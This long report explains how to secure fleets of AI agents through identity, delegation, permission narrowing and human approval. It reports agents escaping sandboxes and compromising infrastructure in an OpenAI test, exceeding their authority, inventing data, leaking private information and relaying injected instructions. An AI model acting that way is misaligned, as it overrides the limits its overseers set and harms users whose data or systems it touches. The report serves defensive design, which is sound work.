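Logging lets people see what passed between agents, though it doesn't prevent contact. To make that possible, each agent needs its own identity. If 200 agents use one account, the log shows that something changed but not which agent changed it. Reid and colleagues want identifiers that distinguish even running copies of the same agent.

In the example fleet, agents only need to download from the package server, so the company can make it read-only. The code repository is harder to restrict because agents use it to exchange work. The company could let each agent write only to its own branch, hide other projects' repositories and log every change. If the agents share a memory, the company could split it by project.

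It can then test the result with a harmless marker. One agent tries to leave the marker in every place it can reach, and an agent that should have no contact with it looks for the marker. If the second agent finds it, the list missed a service or one of the restrictions doesn't work.

### How an invented mailing list became accepted fact

Agents can mislead each other through a service they are supposed to share. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit project AI Digest, agents from several companies work together. Each has its own computer and memory, but they share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 they were organising an event for 100 people.

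AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, so it made an empty one with a name suggesting it was an export of the list.

The other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the help desk. Reid and colleagues estimate that each agent lost more than eight hours.

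Giving each agent its own computer did not stop a false belief from spreading through the shared files and chat, and the agents then saved it in their own memories. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains why such beliefs last. Within a session, an agent can often catch a mistake by checking its log of past actions. But after the agent has summarised its memory enough times, only the conclusion remains, and the next agent accepts it as given.

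These models are well over a year old, and o3 invented things far more often than the others. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but any agent that trusts the file store can still be misled by an unsourced file.

Reid and colleagues recommend recording who created each shared file and on what evidence. In this case, the record would have shown that Sonnet had made the file itself and had no source for it. Agents can also be told to give more weight to verified files. The file store should write the record automatically, because an agent that is wrong about a file may also be wrong about where it came from.

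An origin record can't show whether a file's contents are true, so Reid and colleagues suggest regularly checking the facts agents rely on against a source outside the system. They see some value in mixing models from different companies, but the AI Village already had such a mix and the error still spread.

### One principal's data in another's work

Agents can also pass true information to the wrong person. Suppose an assistant arranges meetings for an office, and one employee's calendar shows a medical appointment. If the assistant handles a colleague's request in the same context window, the appointment is part of the text it works from, and it may mention it when explaining why a time won't work.

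Reid and colleagues call this context leakage. They attribute it partly to training, since most models learn to deal with one user at a time and have no reliable way to track who is allowed to know what. They cite a test by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which agents summarised meetings between several parties. The agents leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, even with explicit privacy instructions. That figure may not apply to other kinds of task. Models also get worse at withholding information as an interaction gets longer, so a short test can underestimate how often an agent leaks.

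The main control is a separate context for each task and each principal. An agent can't reveal what it never received, which is also the reason to keep credentials out of a sandbox. Long-term memory has to be separate too, or an agent could save a detail while working for one person and retrieve it while working for another. Reid and colleagues advise testers to look for leaks in memory and in messages between agents, as well as in final answers.

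Separate contexts don't work for jobs that need data from two people at once. For these, the company can give the agent only the data the job requires. To find a meeting time, for example, an assistant needs to know when people are free but not what their appointments are. Alternatively, the agent can work with placeholders, as it can for credentials, while a trusted program checks whether the agent may output each value. A filter on outgoing messages can catch some of the remaining leaks, though it works better on structured forms than on free text.

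Separating people's data does not determine what an agent may do on their behalf. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, discusses an agent that cancelled a gym reservation without the authority to do so. The agent stayed in its sandbox and used only access it legitimately had, so stronger isolation would not have helped. Nothing checked whether the agent had authority over that particular reservation.

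### Whether isolation can be enough

OpenAI's incident started a dispute about whether stronger isolation is enough to contain capable agents or the models also have to behave better.

Many security specialists blame poor precautions. Keirstead would have made outbound traffic impossible, and notes that high-security tests commonly use a data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, believes an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped this way with suitable software around it: "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes."

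Ajeya Cotra of METR, who examined the incident at OpenAI's offices, disagrees. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motivations stay the same, will look for whatever security holes remain.

OpenAI's findings support her concern about motivation. Its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by forbidden means, and the agents rarely gave up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack.

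There is also evidence that ordinary isolation is falling behind. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites a test whose author concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too many parts open to attack to contain an agent skilled at hacking. This is one reason to build stronger isolation rather than rely on standard products. James Mickens, a computer scientist interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), is working on new software and hardware that would make escapes harder.

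Green recounts that in September 2026, a month after describing its new isolation, OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model because an agent had contacted an outside chatbot. Isolation may be unable to keep up, or OpenAI may just not have finished its improvements, since some workloads still needed upgrades in August.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident and that better-behaved models would not be enough on their own. But they don't consider the control of agents a solved problem. They expect it to keep pace with more capable agents only if companies invest in research, turn the results into usable tools and change their working practices so that people adopt those tools.

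A company testing a model's hacking skills can give each agent a sealed environment with no shared services, and there the security specialists have the stronger case. A company whose agents edit the same code, however, can't seal them off from each other, so how the agents behave towards what they share will always matter. Most companies can't retrain a model, but they can influence its behaviour in other ways. After the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions.

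O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, although they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. With simple measures, such as describing the sandbox's rules to the agent and giving it a way to report weaknesses, models reached outside up to 96% less often.

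At best, that would cut a rate of one in three to about one in 75. The rate in ordinary work should be lower, because the scenarios were designed to be tempting. But if all 200 agents in the example faced such a temptation, two or three would probably still reach outside. The company would have just those incidents to deal with if the agents had no way to contact each other, but if they can all write to one service, the other agents can learn the way out from the two or three that found it.

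## Passing work and permissions between agents

Much of the contact between agents is deliberate, because they pass each other work. In the example company, an engineer might ask an orchestrator to fix a fault in the login page. The orchestrator might start one subagent to write the repair, and that subagent might start another to investigate a failing test. Each handoff passes on a task and some authority to act. The engineer gave that authority only to the orchestrator, so the company has to decide how much of it the subagents should receive.

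### Why a subagent can't tell what the user authorised

A model's input has separate sections for user messages and tool results. Models are trained to follow instructions in the user section. When an orchestrator starts a subagent, the orchestrator's instructions go in that section. As Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out, any task the orchestrator delegates therefore looks fully authorised to the subagent.

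In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of work in a code repository), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. With a single agent, a reviewer can compare the deletion with the request and see that the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If an orchestrator received the same request and told a subagent to delete 14 named branches from the server, the subagent would have a specific order, and nothing in its context would show that the user never gave that order.

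The harness could attach the user's original message to every delegated task. The harness would have to do this rather than the orchestrator, because an orchestrator that misunderstood the request might also misquote it. Even an exact copy shows only what the user asked for, not whether the user had the right to ask for it.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is an agent that uses its own permissions to carry out an unauthorised request. The problem is older than language models. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity standards, describes it as a weakness of systems that attach permissions to each user's account. Reid and colleagues consider language models particularly susceptible because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them.

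Suppose the example company has a coding agent that can edit code and run tests, and a deployment agent that can put new code on the live website.

1. An engineer asks the coding agent to repair the login page and mentions a customer demonstration that afternoon.
2. The coding agent makes the repair, and the tests pass. It has no deployment rights, so it can't update the website itself.
3. It sends the deployment agent a message: the login repair is ready and has to be live before the demonstration.
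4. The deployment agent takes this as a legitimate instruction. It has permission to deploy, so the website's servers accept the new code.

Every permission check passed, but the engineer had asked only for a repair and may not have had permission to deploy anything. The change appears in the server's log under the deployment agent's name, so it looks routine.

Nobody in this example meant any harm. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test in which similar pressure led a single agent to exceed its role. The agent's job was to file access requests, but when a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, it tried to grant the access directly. An attacker could deliberately get the same result by planting an instruction in a file that the coding agent reads.

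The deployment agent's own permissions shouldn't be enough to authorize a deployment. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that each request made for a person also carry that person's identity. The agent can then do only what both it and the person have permission to do. If the engineer has no deployment rights, the coding agent can't trigger a deployment by messaging the deployment agent.

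If the engineer does have those rights, this check passes even though the engineer never asked for a deployment. Thakker also separates the permission to propose a change from the permission to apply it. An agent can prepare the deployment, but it goes through the same review as a person's change before it is applied.

### Narrowing permissions at each delegation

An agent without deployment rights might also start a subagent that has them. To prevent this, a subagent's permissions should be no more than the overlap of its parent's permissions and what its task needs. In set notation:

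$$P_{\text{subagent}} \subseteq P_{\text{parent}} \cap N_{\text{task}}$$

Limiting a subagent to its parent's permissions stops agents from gaining permissions by delegating. The subagent can be limited further to the permissions its task needs. Otherwise, if every subagent inherited all of the orchestrator's permissions, an instruction injected into any of them could use them all.

In the login example, the engineer lets the orchestrator read code, edit one branch, run tests and read error logs. The orchestrator starts subagent A, which later starts subagent B.

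| Subagent and task | Parent's permissions | What the task needs | What the subagent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: write the repair | Read code, edit branch, run tests, read logs | Read code, edit branch, run tests, deploy to a test server | Read code, edit branch, run tests |
| B: find out why a test fails | Read code, edit branch, run tests | Read code, run tests, read logs | Read code, run tests |

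A can't deploy to the test server because the orchestrator doesn't have that permission itself. B can't read the logs even though the orchestrator can, because A never received that permission. B has to report the problem to A, which can ask the orchestrator to look up the relevant lines. No agent in the chain can have a permission that the orchestrator lacks, however long the chain becomes.

Software can enforce the parent's limit exactly by comparing the subagent's list of permissions with the parent's, but deciding which permissions a task needs takes judgement. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, treats how to decide this as an open question when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. A subagent with too few permissions keeps stopping to ask for more.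 If it has too many, the parent's permissions still limit the damage, even when an injected instruction has led the parent to request everything it can.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. Booth and colleagues raise two questions that comparing lists of permissions doesn't answer: how a company should judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user may see the result.

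Under this rule, an orchestrator must hold every permission that any of its subagents will need, which makes it the most valuable agent to attack. A company can reduce this risk by leaving the most dangerous permissions with a separate agent, such as the deployment agent. That agent doesn't get its permissions from the orchestrator, so it should apply Thakker's test to each request instead. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* reports similar advice from Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal, who would divide a workflow so that each agent gets only the privileges it needs for its own actions.

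### Checking authority when an agent acts

Authority can lapse while an agent is working. The engineer might cancel the repair, or lose access to the project, after subagent A has started. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend checking authority again at every privileged action (one that requires special permission), particularly after a handoff, a delay or a retry. Withdrawing a permission during a task has to interrupt the agents already using it.

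Software can make most of these checks without asking a person. NIST's August 2026 post on agent identity, *Back to the Future*, warns that frequent access requests teach people to click "allow" just to keep the work moving.

When a person confirms an action, the system can record exactly what the confirmation covers. The Biometric Update article gives the example of an employee's request to view a dashboard. The assistant shows the employee what it will submit, and when she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one action she permitted. It then accepts one submission that matches this record. If the reply gets lost and the assistant resends the request, the system returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. Asking for another dashboard or more access requires a new confirmation, and a confirmation expires if it isn't used.

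Such a record would have stopped the deployment, even though the coding agent said the change was urgent. The deployment system would have checked for a confirmation that named this code and the live website, and found none.

The record is of little use if an agent can supply the confirmation itself. For riskier requests, the article recommends a confirmation the agent can't produce, such as a biometric check or a tap on a physical passkey. Otherwise an agent may act on another agent's invalid approval, as one did in OpenAI's incident.

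### Short-lived credentials

Delegation creates more places for a credential to leak. If an orchestrator passes its access token to a subagent, which passes it to another, an attacker can steal it from any of the three. Thakker warns of the same risk with proxies that forward a caller's token between services. Each agent should get its own token, limited to its task.

NIST finds that many developers instead give agents long-lived keys, because that is the quickest way to get a prototype working. Such a key usually gives access to everything a service offers, and it works for anyone who has it. Developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where other agents can read them.

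A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it. Thakker also suggests tying the token to the machine or container that requested it, so that a copy won't work elsewhere. He warns against leaving a refresh token in the same environment, because a program can exchange it for new access tokens, so it amounts to a long-lived secret. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

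Short token lifetimes also restrict subagents that keep running after their orchestrator has stopped. An agent can still misuse a valid token, so the checks on each action remain necessary.

### An identity for each running agent

People have long shared logins when a system gave them no convenient way to delegate, and NIST reports that they now do the same with agents. An agent that uses an employee's login can reach everything the employee can, and its actions appear in the log as the employee's. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said at the event covered by MeriTalk that he would not want to give an agent his own privileges.

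Thakker would give every agent its own identity, but distinguishes agents that work for the whole business from those that work for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the whole business, so it acts under its own identity alone. It can read the queue but change only the tickets' labels and routing. An agent that changes infrastructure usually works for a particular engineer, so its requests carry both identities and the logs show both names.

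Investigators need to tell running copies of an agent apart and know whom each copy was working for. Reid and colleagues describe three ways to lose this second piece of information: several principals share one account, an agent serves many people without recording which task belongs to whom, or the company never connects the agent's identity to an accountable person. Companies can prevent this by naming an owner for every agent and recording the principal for every task.

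A company whose 200 agents each start ten subagents a day needs 2,000 new identities a day, so software has to create and remove them. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* lists problems that can arise if it doesn't, including identities that outlast their agents and dormant credentials that someone else can exploit. An agent can also gain new abilities without anyone reviewing whether its existing access still makes sense.

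Anthropic gives Claude Cowork a token that an administrator can revoke without affecting the user's own access, but it still considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's permissions. It suggests that the answer may be a blend of the two. Thakker's design is one such blend, and it suits delegation well because it records the agent and the person separately.

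### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST is trying to turn these ideas into practical guidance. Its February 2026 concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and in October it published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity that can be traced to whoever launched it, and they call for its access to be minimal, temporary and revocable.

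According to the tenets, stopping a confused deputy takes several measures together: controlled delegation, minimal permissions, access rules kept separate from the agent's own decisions, and deterministic access decisions, which give the same answer every time for the same facts. A language model can't reliably make deterministic decisions, so ordinary software should decide whether a request may proceed.

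Companies can build much of this from existing standards. OAuth 2.0 lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. Its Token Exchange extension records the agent and the user as separate parties, and its Rich Authorization Requests extension can limit a request to one action on one resource. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities. Other specifications, such as Transaction Tokens, are meant to carry authority along a chain of agents and narrow it at each step.

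NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten tenets. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its digital identity programme, said in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts this kind of work. Most of the people NIST heard from want to adapt existing standards, but some want to start afresh. NIST plans to publish a practice guide with worked examples. As of November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's official page, was still inviting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

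### Structured handoffs

An agent with the right permissions can still do the wrong thing if it misunderstands the task. Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney for a conference the following week, with two nights in a nearby hotel. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent.

In the first version, the chatbot sends an accurate plain-text summary that omits where the contractor is travelling from and which class to book. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, since most of its customers are, and books a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

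In the second version, the chatbot has to fill in a form with fields for the departure airport, destination, date and cabin class. It leaves the airport and class empty because it doesn't know them. The booking agent sees the gaps, stops, and asks the chatbot to get the answers from the contractor. In a structured handoff like this one, the agents agree on a fixed format in advance, and software can check that each message is complete.

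Reid and colleagues cite a study in which poor coordination between agents, including withheld information and failure to ask for clarification, caused about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems. They also cite a test of a three-part system in which a flawed plan at the first step was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. Catching a mistake at the handoff is therefore safer than relying on the next agent to notice it.

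A form shows when information is missing but doesn't ensure that the information is correct. If the chatbot had filled in a guess for the departure airport, the booking agent would have had no reason to stop. The format should let an agent mark a value as unknown, and the instructions should require it to ask instead of guessing. Reid and colleagues also suggest logging what each agent inferred from a message, so investigators can find where an invented detail first appeared.

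A handoff form can include a field for the person who approved the task, but the sending agent fills it in, so it doesn't prove that the person approved. The receiving system should look up the approval in a record that agents can't edit, as in the dashboard example.

### Claude Code's checks at delegation and return

Some tasks are too open-ended to fit in a form. Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a language model to approve or block actions in the user's place, therefore checks handoffs between agents as well as individual actions.

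The automated approver makes its first check when an agent delegates work. It compares the instruction with what the user asked for and can block the delegation. This check has to happen before the subagent starts, while the approver can still see that the agent chose the task itself. The subagent receives the instruction where a user's request would normally appear, so an approver watching only the subagent may lack the context to question it. In the example with the 14 branches, the first check is the best chance to notice that the user never asked for them to be deleted.

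If subagents delegate further, a check that compares each instruction only with the one before it could miss a gradual change. "Clean up" might become "remove unused branches", then "delete everything older than a month". A harness can guard against this by including the user's original words in every check.

The second check happens when a subagent returns its results. A subagent with a harmless task may have read a web page that contained an injected instruction, so the approver reviews everything the subagent did. If something looks wrong, the approver puts a security warning in front of the results, but the orchestrator still receives them.

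Anthropic doesn't say why the second check only warns, but the timing may explain it. Refusing a delegation loses little, because no work has started and the orchestrator can try a safer approach. By the time results come back, the subagent has already acted. Discarding its report wouldn't undo those actions, and a false alarm could waste hours of good work. The orchestrator's later actions must also still pass the approver.

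The weakness is that the orchestrator, itself a language model, decides how seriously to take the warning. Anthropic doesn't give separate error rates for the two handoff checks, so it is hard to know how much protection they add. If the results will be used directly in an irreversible action, a company could reasonably hold any flagged report until a person has read it.

### How far to trust a subagent's report

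Delegation can protect an orchestrator from prompt injection. Suppose the orchestrator needs to know which version of a software package fixes a security flaw. If it searches the web itself, any instruction planted on the pages it reads enters its context, and it has broad permissions that the instruction could exploit. It can instead send a subagent that can read web pages but has no credentials and can't edit code, so an injected instruction can do much less harm. The subagent returns a few facts, and the orchestrator never sees the pages.

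But Anthropic warns that this arrangement can create a new route for the same attack. An orchestrator may trust a report from its own subagent more than it would trust a web page. If an attacker writes on a web page that the package's maintainers advise switching off signature checks before installing it, and the subagent repeats this in its report, the orchestrator may accept it as the subagent's own finding.

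A structured report leaves less room for such advice. If its only fields are a version number and the source page, software can reject anything else. An attacker could still supply a false version number, so the orchestrator should trust a report no more than the least reliable text the subagent read.

Applying that rule to every detail would mean redoing much of the subagent's work. A company can instead verify only the facts that a privileged action depends on, using a source the subagent didn't use. A second subagent that reads the same web pages would encounter the same planted text, but the package publisher's signed release list would show whether the version exists and what it fixes.

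## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

An agent with the right permissions can still misuse them, so a company has to decide which permitted actions need a person's approval. The sandbox boundary alone is a poor basis for that decision. If every action that crossed it needed approval, the example company would have 864 requests an hour, many of them for harmless downloads, while an agent could still ruin a week's work inside its workspace without asking anyone.

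*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably also misjudge the risk of its actions.

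### A procedure for sorting actions

The company first needs a list of what its agents can do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* treats an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions as the provider's basic compliance task. Each entry should name the target as well as the action, because the same action can carry different risks with different targets. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to upload it to a public code-sharing site, which could have leaked it.

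For each action, the company then asks five questions.

- **Could someone undo it?** Someone also has to notice the mistake while undoing it still helps. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall an email.
- **How much harm could it do?** The answer depends partly on quantity. One of Anthropic's agents tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers), when stopping a single process would have been routine.
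- **Does it affect outsiders?** Customers and other companies haven't agreed to the risk, and the company's backups may not help them.
- **Is it new?** If agents have never used a tool before, the company has no record of how often it goes wrong.
- **Could the available reviewer judge it?** A person who can't tell a good request from a bad one adds delay but little protection.

Anthropic studied harmful sessions using a scale from 0 to 10, on which overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The scale combines the size of a harm with its reversibility, but a company deciding on controls should consider them separately. Good backups help with a large, reversible loss, but not with a small harm that can't be undone, such as a rude email to one customer.

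The company can now go down the following list and give each action the first treatment that fits.

1. Forbid it if it could do severe harm and either no agent's job requires it or no reviewer could judge it.
2. Make it wait for a person if it could do serious harm, if it affects outsiders, or if nobody could undo it in time.
3. If it is new, make the first few uses wait, then sort it again in light of what happened.
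4. Let it run with a record if it changes something that other people or agents use.
5. Let it run freely otherwise.

An action missing from the inventory should wait, which fits the agencies' advice that agents stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain.

The procedure has to apply to single actions, not whole tasks. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch on every device and "clean up the firewall logs." If the company had approved patching as a task, the agent would destroy the evidence in those logs without separate approval.

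### The procedure applied to 200 agents

The results for the example company might look like this. Every agent leaves a trace, but an action that "runs with a record" also goes on a list that someone regularly checks.

| Action | Could someone undo it? | Worst plausible harm | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code and run tests in its own workspace | Yes | One task's work is lost | Runs freely |
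| Download a package from the read-only server | Yes, by rebuilding the sandbox | One sandbox has a faulty package | Runs freely |
| Save code to its own branch | Yes | The team is confused about which version to use | Runs with a record |
| Start a subagent with narrower permissions | Mostly, by stopping it | Wasted work, within the parent's permissions | Runs with a record |
| Merge code into the shared main version | Yes, but other agents may have built on it | Every team works from faulty code | Waits for a programmer who knows that code |
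| Have a new package added to the server | Not once agents have run it | Malicious code reaches all 200 sandboxes | Waits for a security engineer |
| Put code on the live website | Only partly | Customers can't log in or lose orders | Waits for the engineer responsible for the site |
| Delete rows from the customer database | Only from a recent backup | Customers lose data | Waits for a database administrator |
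| Connect to a new outside address | Not if data has left | Customers' data leaks | Waits for a security engineer |
| Use a newly installed tool | Unknown | Unknown | First few uses wait for the tool's owner |
| Change its own permissions or configuration files | Not reliably | The other rules stop working | Never allowed |
| Delete logs | No | Nobody can reconstruct an incident | Never allowed |
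| Send passwords or private code outside the company | No | An attacker gains access to its systems | Never allowed |

The bans apply only to agents, so people can still do these things themselves. In Claude Code's auto mode, the automated approver should never allow certain actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside address. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. NVIDIA's rule for configuration files likewise lets only the user change them.

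The agencies are slightly more permissive about logs. They would quarantine a request to delete logs until a person reviews it, though they also advise giving agents no write access to them. A ban is simpler here because repairing code never requires deleting a log.

A company can relax the approval rules for some actions by making them easier to undo. If deleted rows stay recoverable for 30 days, a small deletion might only need to be logged. If new code goes to 1% of a website's visitors first and software withdraws it when errors rise, some deployments could go ahead without approval. This takes engineering work, but it reduces the number of approval requests without requiring anyone to accept more risk.

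### When harmless actions add up

The table classifies each action separately, which can fail when several agents contribute to the same outcome. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, even when one organisation controls them all.

Suppose the company keeps three backups of its customer database, each with a different storage service. Engineers in three teams independently ask an agent to reduce storage costs.

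1. Each agent finds a large backup in the service its team uses.
2. It checks the other two services and sees that both still have a copy.
3. Deleting a spare copy is harmless, so the company's rules let the action run with a record.
4. All three agents delete their copies within the same minute.

The company now has no backups. Any reviewer would have questioned a request to delete all three, but no single request covered them all. Each agent's check was correct when it ran, and each service's log shows one routine deletion. The company had classified deleting a backup as harmless because it assumed the other copies would remain, but other agents could delete those copies.

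To prevent this, the company needs a rule about the outcome, such as keeping at least two backups. One program has to receive all deletion requests, handle them in turn, and hold any that would break the rule. The agents' own harnesses can't do this if each one handles only its own agent's requests. The reviewer should also see the running total, because a request to "delete a spare backup" doesn't show that this would be the second of three backups to be deleted.

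Similar limits can cover the whole fleet's spending, the number of customers it emails in an hour, or the share of servers it restarts at once. When the fleet reaches a limit, the next action waits for a person's approval, even if it normally wouldn't need it.

These rules only cover outcomes that somebody has thought of. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may chain actions in unexpected sequences that turn minor errors into major problems. A general cap on how many changes the fleet can make in an hour gives people some time to notice such a sequence, but it doesn't identify which sequences are harmful.

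### Reviewing the plan, each action or the result

A person can also review an agent's work at different moments. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair the login page.

If the agent presents a plan first, the engineer can see how it has understood the task. If it intends to rewrite the whole login system when one line needs fixing, the engineer can stop it before it starts. But the agent may depart from the plan when a step fails. Plan review therefore protects more if the harness limits the agent to what the plan covers, so that an agent approved to change the login files has to ask again before changing others. The approved plan can also be attached to each delegated task as a record of what the engineer accepted.

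A request to approve a single action shows the exact command and its target just before it runs, but may not show the reason for running it. Deleting a table of old login sessions, for example, could be sensible in one repair but disastrous in another. A reviewer who sees the steps one by one may also approve ten steps that are reasonable individually but not together.

Reviewing the finished result lets the agent work without interruption and gives the reviewer something to test. According to Anthropic, Adobe uses agents to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers review the finished changes. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, research agents work overnight and have changes ready by morning.

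Reviewing finished work is effective for code because a proposed change has no effect until someone merges it. But the review doesn't cover what the agent did along the way. The finished code may look perfect even if the agent emailed a customer or sent a password to an outside site while writing it.

The example company can use all three. Engineers review plans for large or ambiguous tasks, the actions marked "waits" in the table need approval when they come up, and a programmer reads the finished code before it is merged into the main version. Anthropic promotes automatic approval for everyday work but advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

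### Why users reject more plans than actions

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people check plans more closely, and suspects that many approve commands by reflex. This is plausible because a plan uses ordinary language and arrives while the user is still thinking about the task, whereas a permission request often interrupts something else.

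The figures don't prove that plan review is safer. Users can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design. Anthropic acknowledges that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. A rejection rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many plans or requests were bad.

The two rates also count different things, since one plan can cover a task that produces many permission requests. If a user rejected each request independently with a probability of 3%, the chance of rejecting at least one of $n$ requests would be:

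$$1 - 0.97^n$$

With 16 requests, this comes to about 39%, the same as the rate for plans. Real decisions aren't independent, but the calculation shows that users could object to as many tasks through permission requests as through plans.

A fair comparison of plan review and permission requests would hide the same dangerous step in both and count how often reviewers noticed it. Anthropic has planted dangerous commands in permission requests, and reviewers missed most of them, but that test didn't include plans. Without such a comparison, a company has good reason to add plan review but little reason to let it replace approval of irreversible actions.

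### How long an approval should last

NVIDIA rejects saved approvals for actions that break a sandbox's isolation rules, and an example shows why.

Suppose an engineer lets an agent connect to a file-sharing site to download a test image, and the harness saves the approval. A week later, an agent reads an injected instruction to upload the company's code to the same site. Because of the saved approval, the harness allows the connection without prompting anyone. The engineer considered only one download, but the approval covers every later connection to the site, including connections by all 200 agents if they share the same settings.

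Software can also wrongly rely on an earlier permission check, even when no person clicks to approve anything. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that checks permissions only when it starts. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses. Because the agent doesn't check permissions again, the attacker can reach account-management functions that should have required a new check each time. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

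As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without further approval. Many had allowed any command that starts a Python or Node program, which Anthropic considers essentially the same as allowing every command.

NVIDIA accepts a few standing exceptions, such as reading one specific key file. Someone who writes such an exception has to think about all its later uses and can define it narrowly, whereas a user who clicks "always allow" mid-task is usually thinking only about that task. If staff approve the same action every day, the company should therefore put it through the sorting procedure again and change the rule deliberately.

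A system can also reduce the number of approval requests by grouping them. A reviewer could approve 30 listed changes to support tickets at once, as long as the approval covers only those 30.

### Matching requests to reviewers

Approval only helps if the reviewer understands the request, so Anthropic doesn't expect Claude Cowork's office users to judge shell commands. It gives the example of a command that deletes every temporary file in a folder and its subfolders. An office worker would see this command as a line of symbols. When an exception would need expertise the typical user lacks, Anthropic advises administrators to set an always-on boundary with no exceptions.

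Some requests can instead be put in terms the user understands. The harness could run the deletion on a copy of the folder and show the office worker the names of the 214 files that would be deleted. The worker may well recognise one they need. The harness has to produce the list, because an agent that misunderstood the command would probably also describe it wrongly. A list of files won't help an office worker decide whether a network connection is safe, so a fixed boundary is better for that kind of request.

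Technical staff also can't judge every action. A programmer who can judge a code change may not know whether an email to a customer makes a binding promise, or whether a database deletion breaks a rule on keeping records. The table therefore lists a different reviewer for each kind of action. If the database administrator is asleep, the deletion should wait until morning instead of going to whichever engineer is awake.

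### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the AI Act's rules on human oversight as they stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
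- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising people on camera, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. For other systems, oversight measures must suit the risks, context and level of autonomy. Effective oversight of an agent that takes harmful, irreversible actions probably involves approving some of them first, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require this.

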